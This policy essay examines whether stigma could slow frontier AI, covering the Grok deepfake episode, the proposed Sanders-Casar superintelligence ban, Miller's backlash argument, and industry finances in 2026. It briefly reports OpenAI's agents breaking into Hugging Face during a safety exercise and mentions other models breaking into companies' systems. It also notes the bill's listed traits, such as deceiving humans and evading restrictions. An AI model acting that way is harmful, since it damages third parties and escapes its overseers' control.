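General-purpose tools are harder to deal with. In January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results on the social network X. Nobody had built Grok to do this, so a ban on purpose-made tools would not have covered it. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and xAI restricted the feature. The EU's prohibition also covers general-purpose systems that companies sell without reasonable safeguards against making these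 images.

An AI company can obey that rule by refusing one kind of request and keep the rest of its business. Meta and Google supported the Take It Down Act, much as chemical companies came to support the ban on chemical weapons. Deepfakes are therefore probably the easiest target in AI to stigmatize, but stigmatizing them would not slow the development of stronger models. It might even help the developers, because a company that blocks such images looks responsible. Other uses are harder to stigmatize. With autonomous weapons, for example, outsiders can seldom tell whether a human made the decision.

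### Testing a ban on superintelligence

On September 23, 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The bill has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress, but it is a serious attempt to define the target in legal terms.

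*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published before the full text, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violators and compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Landmine campaigners similarly compared mines to weapons of mass destruction.

Suppose a company sells offices an AI assistant that drafts letters, summarizes contracts and writes small programs to tidy up spreadsheets. Nobody would call it a weapon. Whether the bill would ban it depends on which part one applies.

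The summary defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The assistant probably meets this definition, because it writes, translates and programs at least as well as an ordinary office worker, and those tasks cover a fairly broad range.

The sponsors then raised the threshold. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text covers only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The assistant might now fall outside the bill, depending on which humans it is compared with, because it would beat a typical adult at most written work but often lose to a specialist. "Most" is also hard to check because there is no agreed list of all cognitive tasks.

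A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An office assistant presumably falls outside this definition, although nobody can safely test whether it does.

The bill's list of warning signs causes more trouble. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic," meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the ability to deceive humans, to modify a system's own functions and to help someone design nuclear,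 chemical or biological weapons.

Our assistant writes programs, as AI researchers do for much of their time. If it runs on a frontier model, that model can probably do a fair amount of AI research when asked. The sponsors themselves announced that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." An accounting firm that had downloaded such a model to its own computers would then possess a banned system, and Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

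Reason, a libertarian magazine, dislikes the bill, but its reading is hard to dismiss because it relies on the bill's wording and the sponsors' own description of current models. A court could read the clause more narrowly, as covering only systems that automate the whole research process, which an office assistant can't do alone. Casar clearly wants a narrower result. He told reporters the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

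The pause uses a simpler test. It applies to systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, or ten trillion trillion. Engineers estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program corrects it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text needs about:

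6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This is just over the threshold. A model with half as many parameters, trained on the same text, would need 6 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the threshold, though it might do nearly as well at office work. The test is easy to apply and does not depend on a model's purpose. Better models will also fall below the threshold every year, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

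Whether a chemical counts as a weapon under the Chemical Weapons Convention depends on its purpose, but the Sanders and Casar bill classifies AI systems by what they can do, so selling a system to offices is no defense. The sponsors chose this test because they fear a system that could act against people whatever its owner intended, whereas a chemical is used as a weapon only if someone decides to use it that way.

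President Trump has made superintelligence harder to single out as a target. In September he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the name catches on, a campaign against superintelligence will sound like a campaign against all AI, including everyday office software.

### Can people condemn something that does not exist?

Reason also objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Many people would add that it makes no sense to outlaw something nobody has built, especially when experts disagree about whether it would be dangerous.

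Governments banned blinding lasers before any army used them, so campaigners don't always have to wait for victims. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Sanders thinks, a campaign that starts only after the first victims could be too late.

But the lasers were much easier to describe than superintelligence, which has no equivalent of the protocol's eye-chart test. The protocol also did not ban existing lasers, while the bill's list of precursor traits seems to cover models that companies already sell. The precedent therefore supports an early ban on something people can define and nobody yet depends on. The bill's core prohibition comes closer to meeting those conditions than its list of traits does.

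### Companies and the people who work for them

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, targets people as well as the technology. It presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people cannot control. A campaign against companies and chief executives does not have to make its targets recognizable, because the public already knows who they are.

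Choosing what to stigmatize is hard. The announcement also cited an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The stigma from that attack is event stigma, which people may forget because OpenAI can apologize and improve its tests. Core stigma would require people to think that building ever stronger models is disgraceful even when nothing goes wrong.

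AI executives are also unusual targets because, unlike tobacco executives, they agree with part of the charge. Cappelletti reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have all called for more government oversight, against Trump's wishes. Sanders uses this against them, arguing that leaders who admit they are losing control should not make their products more powerful. Others will see the same admission as a sign of conscience and find it hard to despise people who ask for regulation.

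Shame on a company doesn't make anything illegal, so customers can switch to its rivals, as they could with face recognition.

### Geoffrey Miller's case for moral stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made the most ambitious argument for this target in a 2023 essay. Forecasters were then debating when artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) would arrive. Miller thought they focused too much on the technical difficulty and assumed that money and talent would keep growing, when public outrage could cut off both. He did not say in the essay whether that would be good, but he supported a peaceful backlash in the discussion that followed.

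Films had already taught people to fear AI, so Miller thought a backlash needed only a trigger. The trigger might be unemployment among lawyers, programmers and other professionals, who would have the education and free time to organize. It might also be disgust at sexual uses of AI, or a killing in which someone used AI as a weapon. Outrage over any of these could spread to AI research in general and affect developers.

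- **Talent.** Researchers enjoy high status and have little practice at being hated. If friends, parents and possible partners came to see their work as evil, many could move to other well-paid jobs in computing.
- **Funding.** Ethical investors would exclude AI companies, and rich families would not want to finance something that might kill their grandchildren. Stigma on a small developer would also taint a large company that owned part of it, and shareholders would press that company to get rid of it.
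- **Suppliers.** Chipmakers, cloud companies, banks, law firms and even caterers would worry about their own reputations and stop serving AI developers.
- **Law.** Politicians find it easier to ban what voters already despise. People would also help enforce such a ban by reporting colleagues and neighbors who broke it.

These effects could reinforce each other. A developer that loses its bank has trouble paying researchers, who may already be considering leaving. But each step assumes a great deal of hatred. A chipmaker that earns most of its revenue from AI will not give up that business to avoid social discomfort. Miller's argument about funding is also weaker if Berk and van Binsbergen are right that a boycott needs most investors to take part, though it may hold better for developers that depend on new investment.

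The argument about talent has weakened since 2023 because AI now does part of the research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If software can replace some of the researchers who quit, shaming researchers will slow a company less.

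### Chemical weapons and human cloning

Miller offered the bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s as precedents for quickly banning things that disgust people. Neither ban eliminated a large business. Weapons were a tiny part of the chemical industry's sales. The chemical weapons ban was not quick, since almost seventy years passed between the Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

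Human cloning is the better comparison, because people condemned it before anyone had done it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Less than a year later, European countries opened a treaty against cloning humans for signature, and dozens of countries have since passed their own bans. No company has built a business on cloned babies. The bans threatened little revenue, because infertile couples could already use in vitro fertilization and few people wanted a copy of themselves.

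The stigma did not extend to all uses of cloning. Breeders clone prize cattle and horses, and companies will clone a customer's dead dog for about $50,000. Scientists also wanted to clone human embryos for a few days to obtain stem cells for research, and governments disagreed bitterly about whether to allow it. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against cloning babies. Nearly every government opposed cloning babies, but the United States and others insisted that the treaty forbid research cloning as well. The talks ended in 2005 with a nonbinding declaration. The US House likewise voted twice to ban both kinds of cloning, but the Senate never agreed.

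Almost everyone condemned reproductive cloning, but a treaty against it failed because some governments also wanted to ban cloning for research, which others valued. A ban on superintelligence could fail the same way if its drafters include uses of AI that some governments value, and AI has far more of these than cloning did.

### Objections to shaming AI developers

The most common objection is that AI is too useful, and that people will not stay disgusted by something that helps them at work or finds them a new medicine. Campaigners can reply that customers would lose nothing they already have, because today's models could stay on sale after work on stronger ones stopped. In this respect current AI is a substitute for superintelligence, and stigma has worked best against products with substitutes. This reply is strong for customers but weak for investors, who paid for the profits of future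 models, and it does not persuade patients who hope a stronger model will find them a cure.

Other critics say that stigma would have to be nearly universal, because one determined company could build superintelligence even if everyone else abstained. This objection would be decisive if superintelligence were cheap for anyone to build. At present, frontier training needs enormous clusters of chips and specialized staff, so a campaign could achieve something by influencing a few companies, their lenders and a few governments. But training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so the stigma would have to reach more people over time.

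A young movement that shames researchers could also lose its best allies. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong." The landmine campaign gained a lot from retired generals, and a movement that treated everyone who had worked at an AI company as tainted would lose witnesses like them. Harsh demands can put off outside groups too. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach."

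Some supporters of a backlash answer that politeness has already failed, because people worried about AI spent years staying on good terms with the developers, who built more powerful systems anyway. The argument has some merit, but it supports criticizing companies openly, which doesn't require shunning their employees. Campaigners could condemn the work and still welcome employees who leave it or report on it.

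A more serious problem is that the most scrupulous people would leave first. Miller noticed that researchers in other stigmatized fields tend to be disagreeable and thick-skinned, because the rest have gone elsewhere. Consider a hypothetical company with 900 researchers who make models more capable and 100 who work on safety. Stigma drives away a tenth of the capabilities researchers and half of the safety researchers, who presumably worry more about right and wrong. The company loses 14 percent of its researchers and slows down a little, but it becomes considerably more dangerous because the share working on safety falls from 10 percent to about 6.

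The numbers are invented, and the result could go the other way if capability researchers were more sensitive to stigma than safety staff. Campaigners can also argue that safety staff make a company look respectable and help it recruit, so their departure would hurt it in other ways. The risk of driving out safety staff is still the hardest objection for a campaign against individuals to answer, because nobody can direct shame only at the people whose absence would help.

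Another worry is that work would move abroad, above all to China. Trump describes AI as a winner-take-all race. A stigma confined to the United States would not affect Chinese developers, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy and use export controls in the meantime. Sanders points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons.

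Stigma can also cross borders. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists in China and elsewhere condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But China gave up nothing of strategic value by punishing him, and its leaders do see AI as strategically valuable.

Finally, hatred could lead to violence. In August 1970 four men bombed a University of Wisconsin building because it housed a mathematics center that worked for the US Army. The explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had nothing to do with the Army's work, and turned many people against the antiwar movement in the city. Miller insisted on nonviolence, partly because violence discredits a cause. He hoped for enough stigma to pause AI but not enough to get anyone hurt, but nobody can control hatred that precisely.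 Campaigners can reduce the danger by condemning decisions and avoiding language that makes researchers sound like monsters. Miller's comparisons with the most despised people in society don't avoid such language.

### Condemning only the pursuit of superintelligence

A narrower proposal is to condemn only those who try to build superintelligence. This avoids several of the objections, because a doctor who uses a chatbot or an engineer who improves translation software would have done nothing wrong. People would also be condemning a choice, which is easier to see as shameful than a mathematical technique.

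A few developers have made themselves easy targets by announcing that they aim to build superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever helped found in 2024, initially planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence, which is about as close to single-purpose as an AI company can get. In 2025 Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs. But if the word became embarrassing, a company could easily rename a division and continue the same research.

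Most frontier developers are harder to sort. The model that drafts a customer's letters can also write code for the next model, which the customer's subscription helps pay for. Motorola could promise to keep its chips out of landmines because mines were a separate product that another company assembled. These developers have no separate product to renounce, because their next model will be a better office assistant and perhaps also a step toward superintelligence. Employees who work on billing contribute to both.

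Campaigners could get around this by condemning particular acts, such as starting a training run above a certain size without outside approval, or letting AI systems design their successors with little human control, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). Casar seems to be moving in this direction. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it, but in November he posted "Ban RSI" and proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought some Republicans might support.

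A company could give up either huge training runs or recursive self-improvement and still sell software to offices, so these targets come closest to the bargain that the chemical industry accepted. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a huge training run, but recursive self-improvement happens inside a company's own computers. Campaigners would need inspectors or whistleblowers to detect it, which is another reason not to stigmatize the people who work there.

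## Has stigma cost the AI industry money, staff, suppliers or legal freedom?

A campaign to stigmatize frontier AI in late 2026 would face some of the most valuable companies in the world. On November 19, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO). According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), this was the largest IPO in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion offering in June. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, puts Anthropic's value at its debut at $1.5 trillion, and early trading briefly pushed it above $2 trillion.

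The revenue figures below come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The figures for funding and computing power come from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. The number of users comes from *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (Fox 13 News).

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
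| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion, up about 47% in three months |
| OpenAI's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion, up almost 50% in three months |
| Money Anthropic had raised before the share sale | $141 billion, of which it still held $131 billion |
| Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power | About $800 billion |
| People using ChatGPT each week, early March 2026 | More than 900 million |

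The two revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all the sales it makes through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. OpenAI is also still losing money, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales pace did not grow in October or November.

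Many people also own part of the AI industry without having chosen to. By late 2025, JPMorgan counted 30 companies closely tied to AI that together made up about 44 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. An American with an ordinary retirement fund therefore has a financial reason to want AI to do well, whatever they think of it.

### Disapproval without shame

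Americans tend to view AI negatively. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. The research site Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

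These numbers are remarkable for a product with so many users, but they measure worry, not stigma. Someone who says AI is moving too fast is judging its speed, and may still use a chatbot at work, mention it to colleagues and be pleased when a daughter gets a job at OpenAI. Stigma would make some of that embarrassing, as lighting a cigarette in a restaurant is now. Fear can even improve a company's standing, because people rarely fear something they consider trivial.

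Polls cannot show that, so the better test is what AI companies have lost.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The best-documented customer boycott began over a military contract. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the talks broke down. Euronews (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified network. A campaign called QuitGPT accused OpenAI of putting profit before public safety and urged people to stop using ChatGPT.

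After OpenAI accepted a Pentagon contract, the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT rose 295 percent from February 27 to February 28, according to data from the market research firm Sensor Tower in Lee's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* adds that one-star reviews rose 775 percent that day and that downloads fell 13 percent. Claude overtook ChatGPT to take first place in Apple's App Store, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (2026).

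Altman gave way on some points. He wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promised to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans. According to Futurism, he later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy." His company had changed a government contract within days, which gave campaigners who objected to surveillance reason to be pleased.

OpenAI lost far fewer users than the percentages suggest. QuitGPT said 2.5 million people had taken part, but Fox 13 News notes that this included people who had only pledged to leave or posted about the boycott. Even if all of them had left, OpenAI would have lost fewer than three in every thousand users.

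Sensor Tower data in techyes (2026) show that ChatGPT deletions in April were 132 percent higher than a year earlier. But monthly users had grown by 78 percent in that time, so deletions per user had risen by about 30 percent. Nobody can say how much of that increase was about the Pentagon. User growth also slowed, from 168 percent in January to 78 percent in April, but ChatGPT was still adding users.

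OpenAI had a weak second quarter. Its revenue grew 18 percent, to $6.7 billion, and fell behind Anthropic's for the first time. Subscribers who left ChatGPT in the boycott can explain very little of Anthropic's growth. Dina's growth rates imply that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from about $4.7 billion to $11.5 billion that spring, an increase larger than OpenAI's entire revenue in the previous quarter. OpenAI's growth recovered over the summer with new models, lower prices and a bigger push into AI agents.

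The AI industry as a whole probably lost almost nothing from the boycott, whatever OpenAI itself lost. The boycott stigmatized a particular use of AI, but people who left OpenAI signed up with another frontier developer that was building models at least as powerful. Police forces similarly found other suppliers of face recognition.

### Investors who read the warnings and bought

Anthropic disclosed risks that could have led investors to object on moral grounds. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26, contains about 94 pages of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys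 humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

Anthropic's shares opened 34 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading. Companies list every conceivable risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so experienced investors may not have taken the risk passage in Anthropic's very seriously. But a tobacco company would never have volunteered such a statement in the 1960s, when its reputation depended on denying much less serious harms. Anthropic could publish it because its investors were not ashamed to own the shares.

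Investors did ask about public anger, but out of concern for profit. Gizmodo reported in August that Anthropic expected to list the backlash as a risk, which SpaceX had not emphasized in its prospectus. 杨's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, reports that investors at early meetings repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief about other matters that affect profit, including competition, cheap open models and delays in building data centers.

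No large pension fund or endowment is known to exclude frontier AI developers as a group on moral grounds. The nearest example is from October 2024, when Storebrand, which had earlier sold its coal shares, sold about $24 million of shares in Palantir, a maker of data analysis software for armies and police. Storebrand feared that Palantir's work for Israel in the occupied Palestinian territories might break international law.

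Refusing to give AI developers new money would probably hurt them more than selling shares in them. But this tactic is becoming less effective against Anthropic, which now holds enough cash to operate for years and reported an adjusted operating profit in the third quarter. OpenAI has much larger losses, so it would be more exposed if investors began refusing to fund it on moral grounds.

### Researchers and their salaries

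Geoffrey Miller hoped that friends and parents would make AI research embarrassing. So far, employers have had to compete for researchers on pay. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

Scarcity explains the high pay at AI companies well enough, because they were mostly trying to hire a small group of specialists away from one another. High pay doesn't rule out stigma, since a disreputable employer may have to pay extra to attract staff. But if stigma were raising wages, the companies would also have to overpay accountants and receptionists, and there is little sign of that.

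Some employees do resign for reasons of conscience. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million in shares rather than promise not to criticize the company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned a month later and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

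These people gave up a lot, but they are few in an industry that employs many thousands. Leike stayed in the industry, joining Anthropic within two weeks. Like the customers who switched to Claude, he objected to one company's behavior and seems to have thought a better company could do the work.

### Banks, builders and neighbors

Miller also expected banks and other suppliers to avoid AI developers to protect their own reputations. In August 2026, large banks were competing to lend to Anthropic because they wanted a role in its share sale, and the credit on offer had reached $10 billion. Riot, a bitcoin mining company, signed a long-term deal to supply Anthropic with $9.1 billion of computing power. By contrast, most American banks followed Chase Manhattan out of South Africa within weeks in 1985.

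The most costly opposition to the industry has come from people who live near its data centers. *Q1 2026* (2026), by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs that tracks local campaigns, counts at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) counts 833 opposition groups in 49 states.

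The pace then slowed. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion from April to June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion in planned investment from July to September. That figure may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones, which include delays.

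Totals that combine delayed and canceled projects overstate the industry's losses. A $2 billion data center that opens six months late adds the full $2 billion to the total, although the developer loses only the cost of waiting. And a company that loses one site can often build on another. But delays matter more in this business than in most, because an AI company without enough computing power has to turn customers away.

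It is less clear how much of this is stigma. In a Gallup survey from May that 杨 cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their area and about a quarter favored one. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026) gives a lower figure for a similar question, and says developers have begun to fight back and win some cases. But people also oppose airports, prisons and wind farms near their homes, and a resident worried about her electricity bill may not object to the same data center two counties away.

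Statewide restrictions are better evidence of broader hostility because they also stop projects far from the voters who complain. Early in 2026, politicians from both parties proposed statewide pauses in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of becoming the first state to ban new data centers. New York has since begun a moratorium on the largest ones. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida acting before any developer has submitted a plan. However, these pauses mostly give officials time to write rules on land, water and electricity, and a rich company can usually comply with such rules.

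Anger at data centers could still become something closer to stigma. If voters come to oppose the buildings because they despise the companies behind them, cheaper electricity will not win them over. Some protests already go beyond planning disputes. Gizmodo mentions reports of gunshots in several incidents and at least one Molotov cocktail, violence that could damage the movement's reputation.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and a friendly White House

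Two legal actions in the autumn of 2026 arose from AI companies' conduct. On November 16 California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic while investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

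Both cases could prove expensive, but neither is based on the idea that building frontier AI is wrong. California accuses OpenAI of carelessness, which implies that a careful company could run the same experiments. The FTC is using its ordinary power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which it also uses in other industries. If the companies pay a fine and tighten their procedures, they will have answered the accusations. An industry can survive a lot of event stigma of this kind.

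The government's most severe action against the industry came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on July 1. Officials feared what the models could do but still wanted the country to have them, so stigma had little to do with the decision. The cloud computing analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected officials to take an interest in something "powerful enough to scare people," and that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model.

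President Trump has dismissed calls to regulate AI, and Republicans in Congress have followed him. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that to change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, said midterm voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI." Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has made AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University doubts that this will produce a law, because he expects Trump to veto anything Congress passes, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him.

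Disapproval has therefore changed what candidates promise more than it has restricted what the companies can legally do. If it does lead to federal law, that would fit Ansar and colleagues' argument that campaigns against fossil fuels do most of their damage through legislation.

### How the Pentagon punished a refusal

The clearest attempt to discredit an AI company in 2026 came from the American government, which targeted Anthropic for refusing military work. After talks with the company failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply-chain risk," a label usually meant for suppliers with ties to hostile foreign powers. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

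The Pentagon's action fits Link and Phelan's account of stigma better than anything campaigners have done to an AI developer. Officials labeled Anthropic, linked the label to disloyalty, set the company apart from trustworthy American suppliers and took away its government business. They could do this because they had power over the company that activists who call AI executives oligarchs don't have.

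Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal district court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Nolan notes that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the case ends, because customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection. In the short run, the label failed to stigmatize Anthropic outside the government. Claude rose to the top of the App Store in the days after the refusal, and Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter. Many consumers apparently thought the company had behaved well and its rival badly.

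But Anthropic was unusually well placed to refuse, because the Pentagon was a small customer and demand from businesses was growing fast. General Electric and Raytheon sold far more to the Pentagon than Anthropic did, and in the 1990s they would not renounce even a trivial landmine business. Their caution looks more reasonable after what happened to Anthropic. The refusal also did not deprive the military of AI, because OpenAI had agreed to supply it by the end of the weekend.

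### Developers who ask for limits

Some of the strongest calls to slow AI down come from the people building it. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan to curb AI development and wrote that "we owe it to humanity to try" (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes this as a rare moment of agreement among the major developers, though others were still pushing for acceleration. *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that lawmakers responded by calling for further measures, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

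In an essay on November 30, Amodei set out what a law should contain. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models and could block their release or internal use. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly as much access as employees have. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, possibly by making companies wait before they use a much stronger model to improve the next one. The law would also moderate the pace of AI progress across the industry, and export controls would keep China from catching up in the meantime.

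Amodei wrote in the essay that Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on making future models more capable, and that it has postponed its next training run from November to January to improve security and alignment. He added that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, since one defector could put everyone at risk.

In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), safety experts object that such a law would still permit dangerous progress, and Greg Casar repeats his call for an outright ban. The size of the existing delay gives their objection some support. If a company that trains a new model every 90 days added a 14-day wait to each cycle, it would reach any given level of ability about 16 percent later, and probably less, because its staff could do other useful work during the wait. A delay that short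 gives people a little time to notice trouble but hardly changes the direction of development.

Anthropic's prospectus gives another reason for doubt. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry has to. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, but until such a law passes, it behaves much like a company that doesn't want one.

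This somewhat resembles the chemical industry's support for a treaty that would also bind its competitors. Amodei's critics may suspect a selfish motive, since a limit on everyone's speed would tend to protect whoever is already ahead.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest parallel to the refusal of some companies to supply the Army's nerve gas program. Like those companies, Anthropic turned away a paying customer over uses that many people find repugnant, and could still sell the same product to other customers.

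AI companies would give up much more under the proposed slowdown than chemical makers did under the treaty, because better models are their main business. That makes the proposal more impressive if Amodei means it, and less likely to survive once lawmakers write terms that would cost his company revenue. There is also less reason to attribute the proposal to stigma. The chemical companies changed sides after a series of scandals, but Amodei and his colleagues were already worried about the dangers of AI when they founded Anthropic in 2021, before most people had heard of the company. Public anger probably made it easier for other developers to agree with him in September, weeks after their own models had broken into other companies' systems.

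### Does building AI bring shame or prestige?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2026), the software specialist Ali Dasdan argues that reputation currently pushes AI developers forward. Dasdan compares AI on eight dimensions with weapons that governments have managed to limit. Four of these dimensions relate most directly to stigma.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
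|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, mainly military | High, mainly military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Separating civilian from military use | Limited | Limited, though enrichment is partly observable | Not possible |
| Reputational cost of building it | High (taboo) | Mixed (stigma and prestige) | Low (prestige) |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |

The entries are Dasdan's own judgments and aren't based on measurements. In this view, leading in AI wins admiration, so a government or company that holds back looks weak.

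The rating matters because of the race that Dasdan describes, in which each developer chooses whether to hold back or press ahead, and pressing ahead plausibly pays better whatever the others do. Shame could change that choice, but only if it costs a developer more than it gains by racing. In an invented example, a company gains $20 billion by racing if its rivals hold back and $5 billion if they race too. If shame costs it $3 billion, it races in both cases. At $10 billion, it holds back if its rivals race but still gains by racing if they hold back. Only above $20 billion does it hold back whatever they do.

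By that standard, Dasdan's rating is right for the people frontier developers depend on most. Investors bought a record amount of shares in a company that had warned them about human extinction, banks competed to lend to it, and researchers earned enormous salaries. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year despite the boycott of ChatGPT.

The rating fits local politics less well. A state legislator in Maine or New York gains nothing from appearing to support data centers, and the congressman who won Florida's Republican primary for governor had proposed restrictions on them. Being associated with the industry is a political liability in these cases, even if much of that is due to electricity bills.

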